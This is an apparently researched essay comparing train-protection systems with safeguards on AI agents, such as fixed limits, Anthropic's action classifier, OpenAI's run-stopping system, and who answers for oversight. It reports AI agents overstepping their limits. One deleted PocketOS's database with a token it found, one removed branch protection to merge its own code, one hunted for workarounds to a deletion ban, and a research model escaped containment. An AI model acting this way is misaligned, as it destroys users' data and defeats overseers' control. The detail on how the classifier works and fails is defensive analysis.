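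Some drivers have overridden TPWS by resetting it after it braked their train for passing a red signal, then driving on without the signaller's permission. The industry calls this "reset and continue". It brings back the weakness of AWS, because safety again depends on the driver understanding why the brakes came on. A series of these incidents led the industry to review TPWS in 2004. New trains have a redesigned display with three indicator lights, and companies train drivers to avoid the mistake.

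These systems can't prevent some accidents. TPWS isn't compulsory at signals that protect level crossings, and more than half of signals don't have it. Even ATP can only apply the brakes, and a supervised speed curve is safe only if the train can brake as hard as the computer assumes. Brakes work badly on slippery rails. If wet leaves cut deceleration from 0.9 to 0.3 m/s², a train at 160 km/h needs about 3,300 metres to stop instead of 1,100. RSSB points to slippery rails as a factor in two recent collisions, at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig in Wales in 2024. A passenger died at Talerddig, which is on a line with ETCS.

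The computer may also have the wrong speed limit. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, ETCS replaced trackside signals in 2011, and drivers read their permitted speed from a screen in the cab. On the evening of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted automatically and didn't reload the temporary speed limits. The next morning, four trains ran without them. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch.

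Nobody was hurt, but the lower limit was meant to give people time to get off the crossing. If they could see a train from 250 metres away, for example, they would have 30 seconds at 30 km/h but only 11 seconds at 80 km/h.

The equipment on the trains was still supervising their speed, but against the wrong limits. Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* explains that the signallers couldn't tell because a screen in the control centre showed the temporary limits as loaded. In Washington, too, the train control system had allowed higher speeds when information was missing. Like the Cambrian signallers, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on a display that was wrong but looked normal.

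A driver discovered the fault. While talking to the signaller, the driver mentioned that the cab screen didn't reflect the temporary speed limits, according to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018). Some of these limits had been in force for a long time, Modern Railways reported, so the driver probably remembered them from earlier trips. A driver new to the line who hadn't studied the limits beforehand would have had no reason to doubt the screen.

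## Automatic safeguards on AI agents

Some safeguards on AI agents are nearly as simple as automatic train protection, which only has to compare two speeds. An interlock, such as a login that works only on the test database, keeps an agent out of the live database whatever its reason for trying to get in. An action classifier also works without waiting for a person, but it has to assess each action, and it gets some wrong.

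### Fixed limits

The table lists some common fixed limits. A sandbox is a closed-off workspace on a computer, and a protected branch is a version of the code that nobody can change without a review.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Changes outside the workspace | Whether a change inside it is the one the user wanted |
| Restricted credential | Use of accounts and databases it doesn't cover | Whether to delete something it does cover |
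| No network access | Sending data out or contacting strangers | Whether the finished work is correct |
| Spending or rate limit | Spending or acting beyond the cap | Whether each purchase or action under the cap makes sense |
| Protected branch | Merging code without a review | Whether the reviewer understood the code |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss before the delay ends | Whether anyone will notice in time |

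A fixed limit works only if somebody sets it up correctly and the agent can't change it. In the 8,600 transcripts, the agent that merged its own code without a review was working with a protected branch, but it had permission to remove the protection.

An action can be within an agent's fixed limits and still not be what the user meant. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked a user who wanted them deleted.

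Rate limits have a more modest purpose, which is to keep the damage small until someone notices. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The classifier blocked the command. If it hadn't, a limit of ten pods a minute would have stretched the damage over more than three hours, and a supervisor who stepped in after 5 minutes would have lost 50 pods. (The limit is invented.)

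Sandboxes can prevent much more, but they take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that a developer has to configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A developer who wants an agent to update a live website therefore has to give it some access to the site, and the sandbox can't evaluate how the agent uses that access.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

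In April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database of PocketOS, an American software company. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds, Information Age reported. An average reader reads about 36 words in that time. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

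PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud company. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that a deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token, a credential that software uses to log in, on the user's machine and sent Railway a single request to delete the database's storage volume.

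At least two fixed limits could have prevented the loss. The first was a narrower token. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment, such as the test copy, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

The second was a 48-hour delay. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had that long to change their mind, but a deletion request sent directly by software took effect at once.

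TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane also complained that Railway hadn't asked for confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. A confirmation prompt would have been a weaker safeguard than the other two, given how many prompts people approve. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere and recovered all the data. Before the recovery, PocketOS had been rebuilding what it could by hand.

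Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay on deletion to requests from software (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay protects data only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the data will be permanently gone at 6 p.m. on Sunday. Customers will complain within minutes about a missing live database, but it may be weeks before anyone notices a missing archive. Delaying deletion also doesn't help when an agent has sent data to a stranger.

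*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions other companies that lost databases the way PocketOS did, including one whose database an agent wiped during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Prisma, the database software company that published the article, removed the reset command from the latest version of its tool. This is stricter than a delay because the tool no longer offers the command, even to a developer with a good reason to use it.

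A newer way of connecting agents to Railway limits them to a predefined set of tools, and the user chooses which projects they can reach. Within those projects, an agent that has misunderstood its task can still pick the wrong tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the predefined set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

### How Anthropic's classifier judges an action

Anthropic's classifier is meant to assess what fixed limits can't cover, including whether the user agreed to an action. When Anthropic introduced the classifier in March 2026, the company still recommended running agents in isolated environments. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intentions were ambiguous or if it lacked information about the user's systems.

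Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows those that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those later in the project's version history. Actions that the user has approved in advance skip the classifier too, but only if the approval is narrow. Auto mode sets aside broad approvals, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the commands most capable of doing damage skip the classifier.

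Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It works in two stages:

1. An AI model answers yes or no to whether it should block the action, without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs.
2. If it answers yes, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. The action runs only if this second answer is no.

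Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower and more expensive second stage runs only occasionally.

The classifier compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then considers what the user has authorised. It treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised unless the user has indicated otherwise. If a user asks "can we fix this?", the classifier should treat that as a question, not as permission to make the change.

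The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise an agent could argue that an action was safe because the user had implicitly approved it, and the classifier might allow the action on that basis. Anthropic also leaves out the results of the agent's commands, including the contents of files and web pages, since these may contain planted instructions. A separate check scans that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

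If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, a classifier that doesn't see the agent's explanations and results can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic left out the explanations, the results and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

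By August 2026, Anthropic had given the classifier some facts that software can look up. The classifier receives a summary of what has changed before a command that could discard unsaved work, and is told whether the destination is public or private before an agent uploads code. Anthropic also introduced "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Unlike a fixed limit, a hard deny still depends on a model recognising that an action belongs to the category.

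### When agents delegate

Agents often pass part of a job to a subagent. When a classifier that relies on the user's messages checks the subagent, it reads the first agent's instruction as a message from the user, so the whole task appears authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote and block a task that goes beyond it.

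The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, because the subagent might have read something that misled it. This time it reviews everything the subagent did, but it only adds a warning to the results. The first agent then has to act on that warning, which may be the weakest part of the design. In many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, similar warnings led to no correction.

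### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, so the supervisor usually doesn't have to do anything. In the earlier example of agents taking 10,000 actions an hour, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 of them. Each wrong block would normally require one more attempt by the agent rather than a minute or two of the supervisor's time.

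If one action in 10,000 is a fault, the classifier would also let through about one fault every six hours.

Claude Code stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a screen to ask on, it shuts down instead.

Reaching the threshold of three refusals in a row is stronger evidence of trouble than reaching the threshold of twenty in total. If false alarms were independent and affected 0.4% of actions, the classifier would have only about a one in 16 million chance of wrongly blocking any three given actions. Three refusals in a row therefore almost always mean that the agent is making similar attempts, though the classifier could be wrong about all of them for the same reason. In contrast, false alarms alone would produce twenty refusals in about 5,000 actions.

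### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the classifier more practical to use but less safe. It allows about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage wrongly flagged, but also about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage caught. Without the second stage, agents would have to find another approach about once every 12 actions.

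The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only nine of the 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

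Later tests produced lower rates. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, and 7% of a set of artificial attacks after Anthropic had improved it. There are three likely reasons for the difference:

- The later tests used different actions. The planted commands were more obviously dangerous than most real overreach.
- The classifier had changed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used the results to give the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tried new attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved classifier caught about half of those it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.
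- Some of the difference may be chance. With only 52 cases, 17% isn't reliably higher than 11%.

The 17% figure is still the most relevant one for a developer worried about overreach, because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. It is also the oldest figure, and the current classifier may well do better.

False alarms alone could explain another figure that Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that the classifier had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions. At the March false-alarm rate, a session of only 26 actions would have a 10% chance of containing a false alarm, even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

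Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

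### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged coding sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is more direct evidence than the classifier's error rates, which don't show whether people who use it suffer less harm. The comparison covered only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

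Harm of level 7 or above counted as serious. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomized trial. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. The invented figures below show how such a difference could produce Anthropic's result even if both modes were equally safe.

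| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Sessions flagged in total | 1,587 | 4,167 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode sessions might get more flags because agents can work for longer without stopping, which gives the safety systems more actions to flag. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of sessions behind either percentage, so readers can't tell how much this matters. A trial could avoid both problems by assigning the mode at random and checking all the sessions, or a random sample, for harm.

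### Stopping a whole run

A classifier that checks one action at a time may miss that a series of individually acceptable actions is leading to a bad outcome. OpenAI made this point about long-running agents in July 2026. A company can respond by monitoring the whole run and stopping it if something looks wrong.

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected that a research model in a restricted training environment had made contact with the outside world, but the automatic shutdown failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

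In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central system for stopping its research jobs. The system covers every job in which its research models produce output, including training, testing and data processing. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how this works. AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can alert staff or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the stop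 immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. A fault in Control Room could therefore halt every frontier research job. That would be expensive, but safer than the approach of the Washington Metro's control system, which treated missing information as clear track.

The 35 seconds start when someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. An agent taking ten actions a minute could take about six more in that time, compared with 1,500 in two and a half hours. But it could already have taken 150 in the 15 minutes before an alert like September's. A central halt is useful against an agent that keeps causing trouble, but much less useful against one like the agent at PocketOS, which did all its damage in nine seconds.

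OpenAI has also changed what happens if staff are slow to respond. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run is meant to stop if staff can't clear the alert within that window, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In the Metro's control centre, by contrast, the computer deleted an alarm that nobody acknowledged within a minute. OpenAI's monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about 20% of what the model uses to produce the output being checked.

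### Training without the internet

OpenAI now also trains its models in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The automatic stop matters because September's training environment was also supposed to be restricted.

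Without an internet connection, a model in training can't break into a government website or send the police a false tip, and nobody has to recognise those actions as dangerous in advance. But the model also can't practise on real websites, so developers have to build copies of anything it needs to learn to use.

An agent that people are using for real work is harder to disconnect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment for research, then testing and close monitoring for models that the company's own staff use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for models the company releases to the public. A customer who asks an agent to book a flight has to let it reach the airline's website. The customer can still give it a payment card with a $500 limit, which will stop it from buying a $5,000 ticket but not from booking a flight on the wrong day.

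## Deciding when an automatic safeguard must replace a human monitor

A spending limit and a watching person catch different mistakes, so a company has to decide which to rely on for each kind of action. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Can the harm finish before a person could notice it, understand it and act?
2. Can somebody undo it?
3. Is it too rare for a person's attention to last?
4. Can anyone define the dangerous act well enough to block it?
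5. Is blocking it safe?

Speed matters most when the harm is permanent. If an agent wrecks a test database in two seconds, somebody can restore it later. A person shouldn't be the main defence against permanent harm that is either fast or very rare. The safeguard can be a fixed rule if someone can define the harmful act, and otherwise it needs to be a classifier. How it stops the agent depends on whether a sudden stop is safe.

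### How long it takes to take over

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 ships' captains about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Until the call, the ship has in effect been running without the captain. The captains said that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Nine said 5 minutes, and the longest estimate was 10. Experienced captains did not give shorter estimates than new ones.

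The captains usually had enough time. In the calls they remembered as most stressful, they took 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes to act. But a company can't plan around the average, because a captain who needs 10 minutes will be too late for a hazard that leaves only eight minutes.

These times come from memory and include the walk to the bridge. Someone supervising a ship remotely would probably already be at a console, and Wróbel and colleagues cite studies suggesting that a person in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more. But a remote supervisor would have to rely on the ship's own messages and alarms. The captains rated these ineffective in 11 of 37 stressful calls, and rated the junior officer's briefing ineffective in only one.

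An agent that takes ten actions a minute will take about three in 20 seconds and 29 in 2.9 minutes. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, so even a supervisor who responded as fast as someone in a ship's control room would have been too late. Both response times are also counted from when the alarm goes off. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, problems that the operator hadn't noticed waited more than 4 minutes on average.

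### What somebody can undo

Tony Garcia, the chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, decides which actions need human approval by asking whether they can be undone. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, he gives the example of students who ordered 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's AI drive-through because water was free. He concludes that any agent that can order or ship things needs a human.

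A limit of 20 cups would have worked better because nobody would have had to listen to every order. Garcia's own experience also supports using automatic safeguards. His company's agents can produce dozens of proposed code changes a day, and he expects a reviewer with that many to rubber-stamp them. His rule is a good way to find the actions that need protection, but it doesn't show that a person should provide that protection.

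### How much credit a person deserves

There is no fixed rate below which people stop noticing faults. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancer appeared in about 1% of cases, and serious agent faults seem to be much rarer. Because people can miss rare faults, refineries and chemical plants limit how much they rely on an operator.

In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often something will go wrong and then divide by the risk reduction from each independent safeguard. Suppose a tank would overfill once every 10 years with no safeguards. If the operator responds correctly to nine alarms in ten, the tank will overfill once every 100 years. A company that wants an overfill only once in 10,000 years needs another hundredfold reduction, perhaps from a separate sensor that closes the inlet valve automatically.

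Engineers normally credit an operator's response to an alarm with no more than this tenfold reduction. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, sets that limit for a plant's ordinary control system. Because that system usually raises the alarm, the limit covers the operator's response too. EEMUA 191, the guide to alarm systems, allows more credit if the alarm has its own safety-rated equipment, but advises against ever assuming that an operator will fail less than once in 100 times.

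The tenfold credit also requires a trained operator to be present. The alarm has to be clear, and it can't depend on the equipment whose failure it reports. The response has to be simple and written down, and the operator needs enough time to complete it. Companies often require at least 10 minutes, and more if the operator has to leave the control room.

Most approval prompts would not qualify. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which reduced the number that got through by a factor of about 1.2. The classifier caught 89%, a reduction by a factor of about 9, which is slightly less than a chemical plant would credit to a trained operator.

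A company that believes its own supervisors are better can test this by planting faults. If a supervisor catches 29 out of 29, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of faults like those. If the supervisor misses one, they need to catch 45 out of 46 to support the same conclusion. Even a perfect score could be misleading if the planted faults are frequent enough to keep the supervisor unusually alert.

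### What a rule can define

Some dangerous acts are easy to define. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The service blocks agents' actions that violate a company's policies, using automated reasoning, which checks logical statements by proof. The proof can show that an action obeys the policy, but not that the policy is good. For example, a rule against refunds over $500 would still allow ten $500 refunds to the same customer.

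An agent may also find a way around a rule that is too narrow. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, describes an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and becomes fixated on deleting and recreating it. He says that telling the agent it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. He finds that explaining that the deletion would disrupt live systems works much better.

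An explanation still leaves the choice to the agent, so the rule should protect the database instead of banning one command. If a login doesn't have permission to delete anything, the agent can't use it to delete data, whichever command it tries. When nobody can write such a rule, as with an email that reveals too much about a customer, a classifier is the next best option.

### When stopping is dangerous

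Railways had to redesign their passenger alarms because stopping a train isn't always safe. On older trains, pulling the emergency cord applied the brakes directly. This was right if a door had trapped somebody's coat, but it could also stop a burning train in a tunnel, where passengers would struggle to escape the smoke.

On newer European trains, the alarm still applies the brakes if the train is leaving a platform. Once the train is clear of the platform, the alarm alerts the driver, who has about 10 seconds to acknowledge it and can then continue to a safer place. If the driver doesn't respond, the train brakes. This design uses the driver's judgement without depending on the driver to be alert.

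Escalators have a simpler stop button that anyone can press. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that people may not press it when they should, and that an unnecessary stop can injure riders. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

Blocking an agent's action before it starts is usually safer than stopping it partway through. If an agent is stopped while moving customer accounts between two databases, some customers could end up in both and others in neither. Many databases can treat a group of changes as a single transaction, which either completes or has no effect, so the agent can be interrupted more safely at any moment. For jobs that can't work this way, the safeguard could let the agent finish the current batch and then block the next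 one.

### Forty agents

In this invented example, a company runs 40 agents that each take 50 consequential actions an hour, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Together, the agents take 2,000 actions an hour and attempt a dangerous one every 5 hours on average. The table applies the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment to this example.

| | A person approves every action | A classifier checks every action |
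|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous actions caught | 13.6% | 89% |
| Average time between misses | 5.8 hours | 45 hours |
| Misses in 2,000 working hours, about a year | 346 | 44 |

The table overestimates what the person could catch, because they would have only 1.8 seconds to check each action. People in Yan's experiment took 8 seconds, and at that pace the company would need four or five people doing nothing but checking actions.

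Whether 44 misses a year is acceptable depends on the harm. If each takes an hour to repair, the company loses about a week of one employee's time. But if one dangerous action in 100 would delete the company's backups, the agents would attempt this four times a year, and the classifier would let one attempt through about every 2.3 years.

To lose its backups no more than once in 100 years, the company must cut the rate of such losses 400-fold. The classifier cuts it by a factor of 9, so a fixed rule must cut it by a further factor of about 44. A login that can't delete backups should easily achieve that, provided the agent can't find a more powerful login, as an agent did at PocketOS. The calculation also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently.

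AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used a similar calculation to argue against trusting unsupervised agents with high-stakes work. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, quotes him as saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves about a 35% chance of success (it is closer to 37%). The calculation is right if a single error ruins the job, as it might when an agent is moving money. For most jobs it is too pessimistic, because somebody can correct the error.

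By the same formula, the 40 agents have only a 20% chance of finishing an eight-hour day without attempting anything dangerous. With the classifier, there is an 84% chance that nothing dangerous gets past it that day, so the company would still expect a miss on about one day in six.

### Backups, emails, code and plans

The five questions lead to different defences for different actions.

| Action | Time before harm | Can somebody undo it? | Can a rule define the danger? | Main defence |
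|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting backups | Seconds | No | Yes | Fixed rule |
| Sending an email | Seconds | Rarely | Partly | Limits on recipients, a classifier and a delay |
| Merging code | Minutes to weeks | Usually | Rarely | Tests and human review |
| Changing a plan | None until the agent acts | Yes | No | Human judgement |

Deleting backups is the clearest case for a fixed rule. Blocking agents from doing it is nearly always safe, because the worst immediate result is usually a larger storage bill. A company sometimes has to delete old backups, for example because they contain a former customer's data, but a person can do this with a separate login that no agent can use.

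Emails need a combination of safeguards. A fixed rule can restrict an agent to known recipients and 20 messages an hour, but it can't detect whether a message promises a customer something the company won't deliver. A classifier can check for secrets and private data. For messages to outsiders, the agent can save a draft for a person to send. This delay can do harm if the message is urgent, as a warning about a security breach may be, so the company should decide beforehand which messages can go out immediately.

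Code is better suited to human review, because faults are fairly common and the reviewer can run tests and take their time. A fixed rule can ensure the review happens. But this advantage only holds if merging the code doesn't also release it to customers. Some companies release every merged change automatically, so a bad change to a payment system could charge thousands of people before anyone reads the first complaint. Those companies need automatic tests before the release and an automatic way to reverse it.

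A person should decide whether to approve an agent's new plan, because no rule can define what the user wants. The agent hasn't acted on the plan yet, so pausing for review only delays the work. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so disagreement is common enough to keep them reading.

### Fewer approvals, better attention or fewer agents

Anthropic and Amazon's security engineers want to stop asking people to approve routine actions. Anthropic supports this with examples of actions its classifier has blocked inside the company. An agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control.

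Amazon uses fixed bans on destructive actions, a limit on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Each agent also has its own identity. The Next Web reports that the log therefore records an agent acting on a person's behalf, rather than the person acting. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does.

Amazon also introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. It did so after losing orders and revenue in an incident involving advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. These reviews are consistent with Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer examining one finished change has a much easier job than someone approving hundreds of commands. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand is likewise sound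 only if such changes are few and the reviewer takes time over each.

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign agents, and the supervisor's job, so that people can stay attentive. They argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, so somebody has to assess its actions while it is running. Their proposals include:

- having the supervisor record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation
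- asking what assumption an approval rests on
- grouping related changes so that the supervisor can review them together
- planting known errors, and giving the supervisor a break or more training if they miss them
- giving the oversight job to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval

They also warn that careless approvals could make future agents worse. If a developer trains agents on which plans people approve, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write confident, oversimplified plans.

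Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, often faster than anyone can follow. They also argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely and no interface can fix a job with too few breaks. They concede that users may dislike tools that make them think harder, and that measuring supervisors' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

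Their proposals are sensible for important decisions but too slow for routine ones. Thinking carefully for 30 seconds about each of 2,000 actions would take nearly 17 hours for every hour the agents ran. Mitchell and colleagues would also use fixed limits and automatic checks to save people's attention, so they disagree with Anthropic and Amazon less than it first seems. They disagree mainly about failures nobody has foreseen. A fixed rule may not cover these and a classifier may not recognise them, but there is no evidence yet that the proposed changes would let a tired supervisor catch them either.

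A simpler proposal is to limit the number of agents each person supervises. VirtusLab's *Span of control = how many agents you can effectively supervise*, a consultancy's guide, suggests two to four for a developer, based on how much the developer can keep in mind. With a limit of four, a supervisor in the invented company would have 18 seconds per action instead of 1.8.

But each supervisor would then see a dangerous action only once every 50 hours. If they still caught 13.6%, each would miss one about every 58 hours, and the ten supervisors needed for 40 agents would together miss one every 5.8 hours, the same as before. The limit would make the company safer only if the extra time improved detection. Extra time probably would help supervisors review plans and finished code, because they can use it to think. It is unlikely to help enough with rare dangerous commands, since Anthropic's testers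 had only one agent to watch.

The right limit also depends on what the agents do. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* recommends considering the agents' autonomy as well as their number. Four agents that can only draft documents need less supervision than one that can move money.

### Who is responsible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The system must halt "in a safe state". The railways' old emergency cord didn't always stop trains safely. Perez notes that the Act doesn't specify what counts as a safe state or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

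Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates. Most coding agents fall outside Article 14 because writing software isn't in itself a high-risk use under the Act.

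The main objection to rules like this is that they can hold people responsible for monitoring they can't do. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform in effect requires them to breach their duty. He cites the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

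The driver's distraction was a serious failure, but Uber had given her a job in which distraction was predictable. Passi and Singh warn that people who supervise AI agents could become "liability sponges", who absorb the blame without the authority or resources to do the job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a log with 10,000 approvals is very little evidence of that.

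Another danger is that nobody takes responsibility for errors. SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026) describes organisations where people blame each other for an error and everyone involved can plausibly deny fault. Removing the person who approves actions could make this worse, unless somebody else is clearly responsible for the agent's permissions.

Htin suggests deciding what precautions a company owes with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts use in negligence cases. Under the formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. In the 40-agent example, the classifier alone would let an agent delete the backups an average of 0.44 times a year. If each loss cost $1 million, the expected cost would be $440,000 a year, while restricting the agents' logins might take an engineer a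 few days. A court would have good reason to blame the company for omitting that restriction, even if a supervisor had clicked "approve".

Supervisors can still be responsible for decisions they are able to make. Passi and Singh list four requirements for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can do, a sufficient view of its actions, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. A developer who reads a plan to delete the customer archive and approves it after having an hour to think meets all four. Someone with 1.8 seconds to judge a command has at most knowledge of the system and control over it.
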